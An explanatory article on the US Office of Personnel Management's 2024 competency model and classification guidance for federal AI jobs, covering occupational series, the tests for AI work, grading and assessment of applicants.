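# OPM's 2024 competency model and classification guidance for federal AI jobs

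## Why OPM had to define federal AI jobs

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US federal government's central personnel agency, writes the rules other agencies follow to describe, grade and fill most white-collar civil service jobs. On 29 April 2024, OPM issued a competency model for artificial intelligence (AI) jobs, which lists the skills and behaviours the work requires, and classification guidance, which explains how an agency can recognise an AI job and place it in the existing job categories. Congress had ordered most of this work in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and President Biden asked for more in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023.

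Agencies already employed people who built machine-learning systems, but they worked as computer scientists, IT specialists, program analysts and in many other roles. Because of the way the civil service describes jobs, OPM had to run a survey to find out who they were.

### How the civil service describes a job

The present classification system dates from the Classification Act of 1949, now chapter 51 of title 5 of the US Code. Its principle is equal pay for substantially equal work, so someone has to decide whether jobs in different agencies are alike. OPM's *Introduction to the Position Classification Standards* (2009) defines the terms used to do this. A position is the duties and responsibilities that make up one employee's work, and the position description is management's official statement of them. An agency's personnel staff compare the description with OPM's published standards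 to determine the position's series, title and grade.

An occupational series is a numbered group of jobs with similar work and qualification requirements. Accounting is series 510, microbiology is 403, and information technology management is 2210. A job's grade reflects how difficult and responsible the work is. Grades run from GS-1 to GS-15 on the General Schedule (GS), the pay and grading system for most white-collar federal staff. OPM also issues qualification standards, which set the minimum experience or education an applicant must have.

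OPM writes the standards, but each agency classifies its own positions, and OPM can suspend or revoke that power if an agency strays from them. Agencies have a good deal of discretion, as OPM calls its standards "a guide to judgment, not a substitute for it". OPM's *What is a position classification standard* explains that some standards, called flysheets, describe the work of an occupation and refer the user to other standards for the grading criteria. OPM can therefore create a series without writing a new grading scheme.

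A manager must have a position description before recruitment can start. OPM's *Hiring is Hard*, which announces a tool for drafting these descriptions automatically, lists them among the "most stubborn bottlenecks" in federal recruitment.

Federal AI jobs are awkward to advertise because they have no occupational series of their own. Applicants on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, can narrow a search by series code, and Go Government's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for federal job-seekers, recommends doing so. Data science has a code (1560) but AI doesn't, so applicants have to try several codes and guess at titles. The lack of a series also makes hiring harder for agencies, because some hiring permissions and pay rates depend on the series. When OPM approved direct hire authority for AI staff, which lets agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants, it had to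 name existing series that such staff might fall under. PSHRA's *OPM Approves Direct Hire Authority to Aid AI Talent Search* lists them as information technology specialist (2210), computer scientist (1550), computer engineer (0854) and management and program analyst (0343).

Counting AI staff was harder still, because they had no occupational series of their own. Where a series exists, the headcount can be looked up. For example, *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (Hinton, 2026), a proposal to merge little-used series, lists 17 government employees in the sociology series and 11 music specialists.

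Two agencies can also put much the same machine-learning job in different series, with different qualification standards, which makes it hard for either to tell whether the other is seeking the same kind of candidate at the same grade. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2023 that agencies would probably have trouble identifying the requirements for AI positions until OPM acted, Federal News Network reported.

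### What Congress asked for

The Act became law on 27 December 2020 as part of Public Law 116-260, a large spending bill. Section 105 deals with OPM, and its enacted text stands as a note in title 40 of the U.S. Code, *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. Congress gave OPM's director 18 months to do four things:

- identify the key skills and competencies needed for positions related to AI;
- establish an occupational series, or update and improve an existing one, to include positions whose primary duties relate to AI;
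- estimate, "to the extent appropriate", the number of federal employees in AI-related positions at each agency;
- use that estimate to forecast, over two years and over five, how many such employees each agency will need.

The 18-month deadline was 27 June 2022. Congress also gave OPM 120 days, until 26 April 2021, to send a plan with a timeline to one committee in each chamber.

A footnote in OPM's guidance cites the Act as H.R. 2575, which is the bill the House passed on 14 September 2020 (U.S. Congress, *AI in Government Act of 2020*, 2020), not the enacted law. The difference doesn't matter here, because section 5 of the House bill and section 105 of the law give OPM the same tasks in the same words. Hinton (2024) makes a more important error in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, writing that the Act requires OPM to "issue regulations"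 identifying the skills. Section 105 requires OPM only to identify them, which it could do in a memo.

The four tasks depend on one another, because OPM cannot forecast without an estimate and cannot estimate without deciding which positions count. Congress defined artificial intelligence by reference to the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, but it did not define a position "related to" AI. It also used two different tests. The clause on the series covers positions whose *primary duties* relate to AI, while the estimate and the forecasts cover any position related to AI, which could be a much larger group. OPM collected definitions from elsewhere, but Hinton wrote that most of them described AI systems and not AI work.

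In March 2021, three months after the Act became law, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the government lacked the workforce it needed. Federal News Network's *OPM takes first step to identify what federal employees need to know* describes testimony by the commission's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He and other commissioners thought agencies could retrain a decent part of their existing staff for AI jobs, but Schmidt expected capable employees to remain "underutilized" until agencies could identify them.

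### From the competency list to the two documents

OPM published its competency list on 6 July 2023, a year after the deadline. Kiran Ahuja, then OPM's director, sent agencies' chief human capital officers a memo listing 43 general and 14 technical competencies. OPM had drawn them from a governmentwide survey, focus groups and an "environmental scan" of material from agencies, companies and universities. The list was provisional, and an agency could use it in hiring only to the extent that it was supported by the agency's own job analysis, a documented study linking a job's tasks to the competencies they require.

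The memo also promised what MeriTalk's *OPM, OSTP Issue AI Workforce Guidance for CHCOs* describes as a validated competency model and "interpretive" classification guidance. The word "interpretive" suggests that OPM was already leaning towards advice on using the existing job series. At the time, however, its press secretary, Viet Tran, spoke of "creating or improving job categories specifically for AI-related positions".

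Congress had asked OPM to define AI jobs and to work out how many the government had and would need. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 dealt with how to fill them. It required OPM to issue guidance on skills-based hiring, which means judging applicants by the abilities they can demonstrate instead of by their degrees. The stated purpose was to open federal jobs to people with unconventional academic backgrounds. The order also covered data and technology staff in general. The White House wanted a rapid "talent surge", but OPM still had no agreed way to decide which jobs belonged in it, so defining them became urgent. The order lasted only until January 2025, but OPM's duties under section 105 have no expiry date.

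In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed OPM among the agencies with unmet AI requirements. Two months later, OPM sent out a job analysis survey to validate the competencies it had published in July 2023. According to Government Executive (2024), the survey went to staff doing AI work at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, chief information and chief data officers, and other technical experts across government. Because there was no occupational series from which to draw a mailing list, OPM also had to rely on people who worked with AI but had not received the survey to write in and ask to join.

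OPM issued the competency model and the classification guidance on 29 April 2024, 22 months after the deadline. The model came with a memo on skills-based hiring, so that it served both the Act and the executive order. Agencies could already apply the classification guidance during its 30-day comment period, which ended on 29 May. OPM asked them whether its definition of AI work was clear, whether the proposed job title was suitable, and whether they wanted more worked examples. The package did not include the headcount or the forecasts. Hinton wrote that OPM had finished both and handled them separately.

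### Why there is no AI series

Congress had let OPM choose between creating a new occupational series and improving an existing one, but OPM did neither. Its study had found AI work in 29 series (in one passage, "over 29"), most often in information technology management (2210), management and program analysis (0343) and data science (1560). From this and from supervisors' reports about their staff, OPM concluded that either creating a new series or updating one or more existing ones would limit agencies. It had told GAO much the same in 2023. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* quotes OPM's response that a single series was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions".

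A public health agency that wants to apply machine learning to disease surveillance may do better with a health scientist who knows the methods than with a computer scientist who has never seen the data, and the health scientist belongs in a health series. OPM's examples of AI roles include such a post, along with an agricultural engineer who works with unmanned aircraft. A single AI series would also have been hard to fit into the classification system. Hinton treats data science as professional work and program analysis as non-professional, and the classification rules do not allow a series to combine the two. An AI series would have had to be either professional or non-professional, which would have excluded a large group of the people already doing the work.

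But the figure of 29 series is weaker evidence of spread than it seems. Hinton ranks the top three series without giving the share of AI staff in each, so the other 26 could hold half the AI workforce or only a handful of people. It is also unclear how strictly the survey defined AI work. OPM defines it as designing and developing systems, but the guidance's examples of AI roles include an attorney who advises on technology law and intelligence collection. If survey respondents applied the definition as loosely, that explains some of the spread.

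Unlike AI, data science got its own occupational series. In December 2021, acting under the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, OPM issued a flysheet for the data science series, 1560. Edwards (2021), in *OPM Asks Agencies to Implement Classification, Qualification Standard for Data Science Jobs*, reported that agencies had 12 months to adopt it but were to apply the new qualification standard to new positions immediately. Because data science, like AI, is spread across many fields, OPM also let agencies keep a job in its home series and add a parenthetical title, as in Statistician (Data Scientist), if data science was a major part of the work.

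OPM gave data science both a series and a parenthetical title, but gave AI only the title, as in Data Analyst (AI). This is the weak point in OPM's reasoning. In 2021 it had shown that a series could exist without forcing every practitioner into it, so the flexibility it wanted to protect in 2024 did not obviously require going without one. OPM's best defense is probably that the data science series, 1560, already covers much of the same ground, since it deals with algorithms and methods for interpreting data. By the time of the 2024 guidance, it was among the three series agencies used most for AI work, and a separate AI series would have covered many of the same jobs.

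Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who follows federal AI policy, praised OPM's direct hire authority but told Nextgov/FCW in February 2024 that the talent surge could become a "talent blip" without a forecast and an occupational series.

OPM has since moved further towards fewer, broader categories. Its April 2026 proposal would merge 115 series, covering about 4,900 employees, into larger ones and rely on specialty titles to identify specialised work, much as the AI guidance does. A new AI series would go against that trend, but OPM is still reviewing the structure. Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (30 November 2026) reported the start of a review that will eventually cover more than 600 series.

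## Deciding whether a job is AI work, and setting its series, title and grade

Because AI has no series of its own, a personnel specialist who receives the description of an AI job has to decide whether the duties count as AI work, and then which existing series, title and grade suit them. OPM's *Competency-Based Classification Process Guidance*, a checklist for these specialists, recommends editing the description early on to remove incidental and temporary tasks and make sure the rest reflects the organisation's needs, regardless of who holds the job. A budget analyst's job doesn't become an AI job because the analyst has learned to train models at home. If the agency starts giving that analyst modelling work, it can reclassify the position, but under OPM's general rules the position should normally revert when the analyst leaves.

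### The definition and the four tests

In the classification guidance, Hinton defines AI work as designing and developing systems that use machine learning and natural language processing. The purpose of this work is to create, deliver and maintain algorithms, large language models and other systems that process data to make decisions or predictions. It draws on mathematics, statistics, computer science or knowledge of a particular field. The definition can't be meant to require both machine learning and language processing, though its literal wording seems to. That would exclude an engineer who works only on computer vision, and OPM's own examples include an engineer who builds computer vision applications.

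A position counts as AI work when it passes four tests:

1. The work aligns with the definition.
2. The employee does it on a regular and continuous basis.
3. It is a significant and substantial part of the job, taking at least 25 percent of the employee's time.
4. The agency would require higher-level AI knowledge and skills when hiring for the job, in line with OPM's competency model.

The last three tests repeat, almost word for word, OPM's older rule for mixed-grade positions, in which one employee does work at different levels of difficulty. Usually the work that fills most of the employee's time sets the grade. Harder work that fills less than half can set the grade only if the agency assigns it regularly, it takes at least 25 percent of the employee's time, and the agency would need to recruit for the skill if the job fell vacant.

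The phrase "higher-level" in the fourth test comes from the older rule, where it means skills at a higher level than the rest of the job. The AI version doesn't state what the skills are higher than, so a specialist has to guess. The most sensible guess is that it means AI skills beyond those any office worker might have.

Hinton writes "i.e." before the 25 percent figure in the covering questions and answers, which makes it a minimum, but "e.g." in the guidance itself, which makes it only an illustration. OPM probably meant a minimum, because the older rule the figure comes from uses "i.e."

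### A model developer and a chatbot user

A full-time job building and maintaining a model that flags suspicious benefit claims easily passes all four tests. It would still pass if model-building took 30 percent of the week and ordinary statistics the rest, provided the agency would look for the same modelling skills in a replacement. A single three-month pilot would probably fail the second test, since one-time duties generally don't affect classification. OPM's general rules call for reconsidering the classification if such duties go on for several months and seem likely to recur. If a new job has no duties to observe yet, the agency classifies the duties it expects to assign and reviews them after about six months.

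A grants analyst's job fails the first test even if the analyst spends most of the day summarising applications with a chatbot, because the analyst does not design or develop anything. Hinton treats AI tools like earlier office automation, in that they replace or supplement a way of working, but the employee still mainly needs to know the rules and processes.

OPM makes the same distinction in its April 2026 standard for information technology management, series 2210. An employee whom everyone in the office asks for technical help may still be an IT user rather than an IT worker. A job doesn't belong in the IT series just because the agency requires IT knowledge for hiring.

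The line is harder to draw if the grants analyst sets up an AI assistant that answers questions from the agency's own documents and keeps it running for the whole office. That is arguably delivering and maintaining an AI system, and current tools let people do it with little or no code. Most such cases then depend on the other tests. A few hours of upkeep a month would fall well short of the 25 percent threshold, and many agencies wouldn't require the analyst's successor to have the skill.

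### Oversight jobs and the sample work roles

An AI risk and ethics specialist is a much harder case. Hinton lists this role among the guidance's examples and describes someone who educates developers and assesses the technical and social risks of AI systems, from purchase or design through to use. The Department of Defense (DoD) lists more detailed duties in *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, including communicating the results of risk assessments, making sure developers document their work, and dealing with privacy concerns.

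A full-time specialist of this kind passes the second and third tests, and probably the fourth, since OPM's technical competencies for AI include algorithmic audits and testing for bias. But read literally, the first test excludes the job, because the specialist assesses systems rather than designing or developing them.

Many of the other sample roles have the same problem. Only four of the 14 in the guidance have descriptions that clearly involve building AI systems: the AI or machine learning specialist, the AI technical advisor, the interdisciplinary engineer and the interdisciplinary data scientist. The rest include an adoption specialist who supports users, an innovation leader who sets policy, a test and evaluation specialist, and an analyst who prepares for talks with foreign partners.

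The mismatch probably comes from the list's sources. OPM took the role titles from USAJOBS announcements and from DoD's cyber workforce framework, which DoD built to describe the work people do, whatever their title or occupational series. Each role in the framework has a three-digit code, a definition, and a list of tasks with the knowledge and skills they need. According to *Cyber Workforce Management*, a page from DoD's chief information officer, the board that governs the framework added 11 data and AI roles in September 2022. DoD defines its data and AI workforce as the people who "drive and support" data and AI capabilities, a description broad enough to include ethics, testing and adoption. OPM borrowed roles that fit this description and put them beside its own, much narrower definition.

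The framework hasn't fully solved the problem for DoD either. GAO reported that the department had further steps to take before it could fully define and identify its AI workforce.

There is a good case for reading OPM's definition loosely. The first test requires the work only to "align with" the definition, which is weaker than meeting it, and OPM presumably considers its published examples of AI work roles to be AI work. One of its grading examples also supports this reading. The Data Analyst (Artificial Intelligence) in series 0343, management and program analysis, evaluates data about AI projects, sets timelines, allocates resources and acts as a go-between for technical teams and management. OPM gives this position the "(AI)" title without describing any system design.

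A definition loose enough to include this analyst excludes little beyond the ordinary use of AI tools. A cautious specialist could reject an ethics job that another agency accepts, and both could cite the guidance. An agency can create and fill the job either way, but the decision affects the job's title and whether the agency counts it as part of the AI workforce.

### Choosing the series

Most AI jobs are on the General Schedule, so the pay system rarely takes long to settle. The series takes more thought. Hinton expects the main work of the position, its highest level of work and its most important knowledge to point to the right series in most cases. When they don't, the specialist considers four things:

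- *Paramount knowledge*: the most important subject knowledge or experience the work requires.
- *Reason for existence*: why management created the position.
- *Mission or function*: what the surrounding organisation does.
- *Recruitment source*: which series would bring in the best-qualified applicants.

Suppose a mine safety agency wants someone to predict which mines are likely to have accidents. If the hard part is the statistics, and an able data scientist could learn the necessary facts about mines, the job belongs in data science (1560). If a data scientist would misread the records without years of experience underground, the paramount knowledge is engineering, and the model is a means of applying it. The recruitment source usually points to the same series, since the best applicants will already have the paramount knowledge.

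Percentages of time matter less in choosing a job's series than in deciding whether it is AI work. For jobs with mixed duties, OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the new 2210 standard advises choosing the series by paramount knowledge, the reason the position exists and the highest level of work, rather than by the time each task takes.

The choice of series also determines who can apply. OPM classes computer science (1550) and data science (1560) as professional series, which require specific education, while 2210 is an administrative series that relies on practical knowledge and experience. A self-taught machine-learning engineer might qualify for a 2210 job but not for a 1560 job with much the same work.

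OPM's new standard doesn't clearly separate professional from administrative work. It gives designing algorithms as an example of professional work, but its tables for the administrative 2210 series include AI and machine-learning engineering as a specialty and Data Scientist as a position title. An agency could legitimately use that overlap to hire people without degrees, but it might also end up with two employees in different series doing the same job, which the classification system is meant to prevent.

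Some AI jobs fit two or more professional series. OPM calls these positions *interdisciplinary*. If either a computer scientist or a data scientist could do the work, the position description lists both series, and the agency uses the one that matches the qualifications of the person it selects. OPM's general rules have long allowed this. They give the example of a research job on how living organisms respond to their environment, which could go to someone trained in either biology or physiology.

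A *multidisciplinary* position also draws on more than one field, but the fields don't have to be professional. Hinton's example combines data science with program analysis. The term was new to classification policy, and OPM promised to add it to the general rules later.

Until then, the guidance has a rule for settling the series of an interdisciplinary job but none specifically for a multidisciplinary one. It also keeps the rule against combining professional and non-professional work, which is hard to reconcile with the example. The safest course is to pick one series before advertising, using the four considerations above. Neither "interdisciplinary" nor "multidisciplinary" covers a team whose members each contribute their own specialty, or a job that requires a licence, such as practising medicine.

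### When a job can carry "(AI)" in its title

OPM prescribes official titles for most series, and agencies must use them in personnel records. Hinton allows "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" as a parenthetical title in any series, but only if the employee spends most of their time on AI work. A statistician who spends 30 percent of the week on machine learning would therefore not qualify for "(AI)" in the title, even though the position includes AI work.

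OPM doesn't explain why it set a higher threshold for the title, but the two thresholds have different purposes. The 25 percent figure comes from a rule about when a minority of someone's work is important enough to affect the grade. A title describes the whole job to applicants and colleagues. OPM wants titles to give "an immediate understanding" of the job, and someone who applied for a Statistician (AI) job would be surprised to find that 70 percent of the work wasn't AI work.

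Another passage in the guidance makes this less clear, because it lets agencies add a parenthetical title to positions "including AI work" and doesn't mention a majority. The stricter rule is in both the covering memo and the classification section, so it is the safer one to follow.

The "(AI)" title is also optional. OPM's example of a GS-14 data scientist doesn't have it, although the job involves creating and deploying machine-learning products. Counting the federal AI workforce by searching for the title would miss this job and every job in which AI takes between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

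The 2024 guidance added AI to the eleven parenthetical titles that OPM then prescribed for IT specialists in the 2210 series, as in "APPSW/AI" for applications software. The April 2026 standard drops all eleven and lets agencies write their own, but the position description must still contain duties that justify the parenthetical title. An agency can also choose any title for internal use, such as Artificial Intelligence Branch Chief, as long as the official title stays in the records.

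### Working out the grade

The specialist grades the job with the standard for its series. If that standard has no grading criteria, the specialist uses the standard for the most similar work. Hinton recommends ten standards and guides for comparison, but three of them (intelligence, computer science and data science) are flysheets, which have no grading criteria, so the specialist has to look elsewhere for them.

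All the guidance's examples use the Factor Evaluation System, which divides a job into nine factors. Each factor has several levels, and each level is worth a fixed number of points. For each factor, the specialist assigns the points for the highest level that the duties fully match, and cannot give a score between levels. The specialist then adds up the points and converts the total into a grade.

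The guidance's Information Technology Specialist (APPSW/AI), in series 2210, gets these points:

- Knowledge, level 1-7: 1,250. The employee knows enough about software development to guide others in designing, coding, testing and maintaining AI systems.
- Supervisory controls, level 2-4: 450. This measures how independently the employee works.
- Guidelines, level 3-4: 450. This measures how much judgment the employee needs where existing instructions run out.
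- Complexity, level 4-4: 225.
- Scope and effect, level 5-4: 225. This measures how far the results of the work reach.
- Personal contacts and their purpose, two factors with a single score, levels 6-3 and 7-c: 180.
- Physical demands, level 8-1: 5.
- Work environment, level 9-1: 5.

The sum is 1,250 + 450 + 450 + 225 + 225 + 180 + 5 + 5 = 2,790 points. In OPM's conversion table, GS-12 runs from 2,755 to 3,150, so the job is a GS-12, only 35 points above the minimum. If the specialist judged the work one level less complex, it would get 150 points for complexity instead of 225, and the total would fall to 2,715, which is GS-11. One level less on knowledge, supervisory controls, guidelines or scope would also make the job a GS-11. The grade can therefore depend on a few words in the position description about how often a supervisor checks the work.

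Hinton's four examples, side by side, show where the points come from:

| Factor | Data analyst (AI), 0343 | IT specialist (APPSW/AI), 2210 | IT specialist (Data Management/AI), 2210 | Data scientist, 1560 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge | 950 | 1,250 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| Supervisory controls | 275 | 450 | 450 | 650 |
| Guidelines | 275 | 450 | 450 | 650 |
| Complexity | 150 | 225 | 325 | 325 |
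| Scope and effect | 150 | 225 | 325 | 325 |
| Contacts and purpose | 75 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Physical demands | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Work environment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **1,885** | **2,790** | **3,290** | **3,690** |
| **Grade** | **GS-9** | **GS-12** | **GS-13** | **GS-14** |

The data scientist position scores 1,805 points more than the data analyst position. Knowledge accounts for 600 of those points, about a third. Supervisory controls and guidelines together account for 750, so independence and judgment account for more of the gap than technical knowledge does. Complexity and scope add 350, and contacts add the remaining 105.

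The data scientist and the data management specialist score the same on every factor, including knowledge, except supervisory controls and guidelines. Their scores on those two factors differ by a total of 400 points, which accounts for the whole difference between GS-13 and GS-14. No factor awards points for AI itself, so AI skills raise a grade only to the extent that they make the work harder, more independent or wider in its effects.

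These examples have limited use as models because OPM describes only the knowledge each job requires. For the other factors it gives only levels and points, so a specialist can see that the data scientist job received 650 points for supervisory controls but not which duties justified them. OPM tells agencies not to rely on the examples alone.

The borrowed tests can also affect a job's grade when AI is the smaller but harder part of the work. Suppose a program analyst spends 70 percent of the week on GS-9 analysis and 30 percent on GS-12 model-building. Under the mixed-grade rule, the model-building can make the whole job a GS-12 because it meets the same conditions used to decide whether the job is AI work. OPM discourages such arrangements as generally inefficient, since the agency would be paying a GS-12 salary for mostly GS-9 work. An agency with several such analysts might do better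 to give all the model-building to one of them.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, replaced the standard used in the two IT examples on 13 April 2026, on the grounds that IT skills now change faster than classification rules (*Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard for the Information Technology*, 2026). Agencies have a year to apply the new standard. A total of 2,790 points still converts to GS-12, but the specialist has to check the duties against the new descriptions before awarding the points. OPM's wider review of job series will probably change the standards for the other examples.

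A few AI jobs are too senior for the General Schedule. Hinton warns agencies not to assume that a job belongs above GS-15 just because it is somewhat bigger than another AI job at that grade. The type of work determines which system a job above GS-15 goes into. Someone who runs an AI office or is responsible for a program's success would normally join the Senior Executive Service. A scientist doing high-level research in engineering or a related field goes into the Scientific and Professional system, and a top technical adviser who does neither kind of work goes into the Senior Level system. People in the last two systems may supervise staff, but must spend less than 25 percent of their time on it.

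## Choosing competencies and assessing applicants

After an agency sets a job's series, title and grade, it has to decide which abilities to look for in applicants and how to test for them. OPM wrote its competency model to help with this. The model separates general competencies, which many occupations share (teamwork, problem solving), from technical ones, which are specific to one kind of work (data visualization, software engineering). For a GS-12 job such as an IT specialist who guides the development of AI software, OPM lists 17 general competencies and no technical ones, so the agency has to work out the technical requirements itself.

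### How OPM built the model

OPM based its July 2023 list of 43 general and 14 technical competencies on an environmental scan, a survey and focus groups. These methods could show which skills people associate with AI work, but not that an agency may fairly reject an applicant for lacking one. A job analysis survey of employees and supervisors in early 2024 was meant to provide that evidence. OPM then confirmed 40 general and seven technical competencies as suitable for selecting staff across government.

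In the model, OPM reports neither the number of people who answered the survey nor the response rate. This omission is serious because AI staff were hard to find and OPM divided the results by grade, so a few answers could have determined which competencies were listed at some grades. For another survey, its 2024 study of technical skills in the 2210 series, OPM reported that more than 24,000 employees and supervisors took part (Kupor, 2026, *Federal Workforce Competency Initiative*).

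The technical competencies OPM confirmed at each grade look odd. It confirmed none below GS-13, one at GS-13, three at GS-14 and seven at GS-15. "Artificial intelligence and machine learning" first appears at GS-15. Neither software engineering nor mathematics and statistics appears at any grade, although OPM's definition of AI work names mathematics, statistics and computer science.

One reason may be that a skill can be important to a job and still be the wrong thing to select for. OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard Information Technology Management Series, 2210 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an agency should select only for competencies that people need on their first day. Selecting for anything they will learn on the job can "unfairly eliminate otherwise qualified applicants", even if it later becomes critical. So AI staff may still need a competency that OPM's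 tables mark "not rated". A GS-9 trainee might well learn machine learning after being hired, but that seems much less likely for a GS-14.

The variety of AI jobs probably explains more. OPM's examples of AI staff include engineers, policy leads and an attorney, who share few technical skills, so a skill that is vital to the engineers could easily fail to qualify as a governmentwide requirement. In its later work on the 2210 series, OPM divided IT jobs into three clusters and four grade bands before listing the skills for each. It also noted in that work that hands-on skills may matter less in senior jobs, which focus on strategy and oversight. In the AI model, by contrast, nearly all the technical skills are at the top two grades.

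OPM also ranked the competencies by their importance now and in three years, and integrity came first in both rankings. That is reasonable for people whose systems may affect benefits or policing, but it gives hiring managers little help in identifying good AI developers, because integrity also matters in other jobs, such as accounting.

### The separate model for civil engineers

On the same day, OPM issued a second AI competency model, this one for a single occupation. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Competency Model for Civil Engineering, 0810* (Ahuja, 2024) describes a survey of civil engineers and their supervisors, which OPM ran because the executive order called for AI expertise in work on critical infrastructure. The model is for engineers who use AI, for example to predict when a road will need repair or to compare structural designs. Most of them would not meet the first test for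 AI work because they don't design or develop AI systems.

OPM found 26 general and three technical competencies important for these engineers. It confirmed some of them for selection at GS-11 and GS-13, but none at GS-9 or GS-12. It confirmed attention to detail, teamwork and problem solving at both GS-11 and GS-13, and it isn't plausible that engineers don't need them at GS-12. Most likely, too few GS-12 engineers responded. If so, the gaps in the main AI model may also be partly due to too few responses.

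The two models are hard to reconcile on mathematics because OPM confirmed mathematics and statistics as a selection requirement for GS-11 civil engineers who use AI, but not for AI specialists at any grade.

Both models also define Reading and Reading Comprehension in exactly the same words, so an agency that tested for both would score applicants twice on one ability. Respondents to the civil engineering survey nevertheless put Reading Comprehension second in current importance and Reading fifth, which suggests the rankings are unreliable. Other signs of haste are that Technology Awareness has two rows in the ranking table, Design is a technical competency in one list and a general one in another, and several of the attached examples of AI in civil engineering quote company blogs.

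The models still give agencies a shared vocabulary, and OPM has always told agencies to check the competencies against their own jobs. But an agency shouldn't assume that a job doesn't need a competency just because the models leave it out.

### Job analysis for the GS-12 job

Hinton requires agencies to include specific AI competencies when selecting someone for any position with AI work, but the model has no technical competencies at GS-12. The classification guidance partly solves this problem, apparently by accident. Its main text ties the fourth test for AI work, on the skills an agency would require in hiring, to the April 2024 model, but the accompanying questions and answers tie it to the technical competencies of July 2023, which an appendix reprints. The older list is the better starting point for this job because it includes software engineering, testing and validation, and AI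 and machine learning.

Federal regulations require a job analysis, so the agency can't simply copy competencies from either list. The people who supply information for the analysis should have direct, recent experience of the work, usually from doing or supervising it. If a rejected applicant challenges the decision, the record of this analysis is the agency's main defense.

Appendix A of the classification guidance pairs each technical competency with a task, but many of the pairs are poor. It matches mathematics and statistics with entering data into software, so a specialist who copied that pair into a job analysis would be using data entry to justify a mathematics requirement. It matches "value driven design" with adapting to changes in the workplace, and software engineering with designing user interfaces, which is only a small part of software engineering. AI and machine learning is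 given the same task as data analysis, which is to study new technology to develop "innovative AI techniques and equipment".

It is better to begin with the duties in the position description. For the GS-12 job, the analysis might come out like this:

| Duty | Competency | Use in hiring | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide others in designing, coding and debugging AI programs | Software engineering | Required, level 3 | Find and fix the faults in a short program |
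| Maintain AI systems after release | AI and machine learning | Required, level 3 | Work out why a model's accuracy has fallen |
| Evaluate new software and approve test methods | Testing and validation | Used for ranking | Write a test plan |
| Explain technical matters to non-technical readers | Written communication | Used for ranking | Summarize a test report for a manager |
| Follow the agency's own release procedures | Organizational awareness | Not used | None; the employee learns this after starting |

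The levels come from OPM's five-point proficiency scale, which runs from awareness (1) to expert (5). Someone at level 3 can apply a skill in difficult situations with occasional guidance.

An agency doesn't have to repeat the analysis for every vacancy, but OPM recommends reviewing fast-changing jobs, such as those in IT, at least once a year. A department with many similar jobs can also do one study for all of them. The Department of the Interior (DOI) did this for its IT staff, and DOI's *Information Technology Management Competency Model* (2025) lists common tasks and competencies that its bureaus can use to build assessments.

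### Screening, ranking and testing

The two required competencies in the table are selective factors, so an applicant who lacks either is disqualified. Because the consequence is so severe, Hinton sets strict conditions for selective factors. The job must be impossible to do without the skill, and the skill must take so much training or experience to develop that nobody could learn it on the job in a reasonable time. The agency must also state the level of skill it requires. It can't make knowledge of its own rules or planning processes a selective factor, since that would exclude people who have never worked there.

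A selective factor can easily be too narrow. Requiring three years' experience with one vendor's machine-learning platform would probably fail Hinton's conditions, because a competent developer could learn a new platform fairly quickly. Requiring that applicants "can build, test and correct software that uses a machine-learning model" is closer to what the job involves.

Testing and written communication are quality ranking factors. Better performance on them moves a qualified applicant up the list, but the agency can't reject anyone just for lacking them. Treating AI and machine learning the same way, to avoid losing good software engineers, would undermine the job's classification, because the fourth test for AI work is whether the agency would *require* AI skills in hiring. If the agency would appoint someone without them, it should reconsider whether this is an AI job.

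OPM does not require AI staff to hold certifications. An agency can ask for a certificate if its experts conclude that the job requires one, though a practical test would usually be better evidence of a GS-12 developer's skills.

The agency then has to measure these skills with validated assessments, meaning ones it can show are related to the job. The best evidence is a study showing that people who score well tend to do well at work. In the past, many agencies relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated themselves. OPM acknowledges that these often inflate scores, and that a degree requirement can exclude people who learned their skills in the military, in an apprenticeship or at work. It recommends matching the method to the competency. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and the same scoring, suit reasoning and decision making. Work samples and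 simulations suit technical skills because the applicant does a small part of the job.

Experts have to spend time writing the faulty program, deciding what counts as a good repair and scoring the results consistently. But the agency can use the same exercise both to decide who qualifies and to rank those who do. It can also add its own interview to USA Hire, OPM's ready-made set of online tests.

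### What the April 2026 standard changes

OPM announced a review of its standards for the 2210 series on the day it released the AI competency model, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Transitioning to Skills Based Hiring for IT AI*. The review led two years later to *Competency-Based Qualification Standards for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210* (Kupor, 2026), which replaced two older qualification standards with one based on competencies. The new standard applies to the GS-12 example because that job is in series 2210.

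Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026) quotes Kupor saying that a formal assessment will decide an applicant's fitness "for the first time". The headline overstates the change to degree requirements, because the older standard for experienced staff already let people qualify through either education or experience. The larger change is that applicants now have to show what they can do, and neither a degree nor a year in a similar job is enough.

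OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210* sets minimum levels in general competencies for each grade from GS-9 upward. A GS-12 applicant needs:

- level 4 in attention to detail, customer service, interpersonal skills and teamwork;
- level 3 in decision making, oral communication, problem solving and technical competence.

OPM is unclear about what level a GS-12 needs in a ninth competency, information management. The table gives level 4 for all jobs from GS-12 up, but a note beneath it applies that level to GS-13 and above. An agency will have to settle the GS-12 level through its own job analysis.

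The levels also suit some IT jobs better than others. A GS-12 AI developer needs a higher level in customer service than in problem solving, which makes sense for help desk staff but not for someone debugging a machine-learning system. An agency can raise the level for problem solving if its job analysis supports that.

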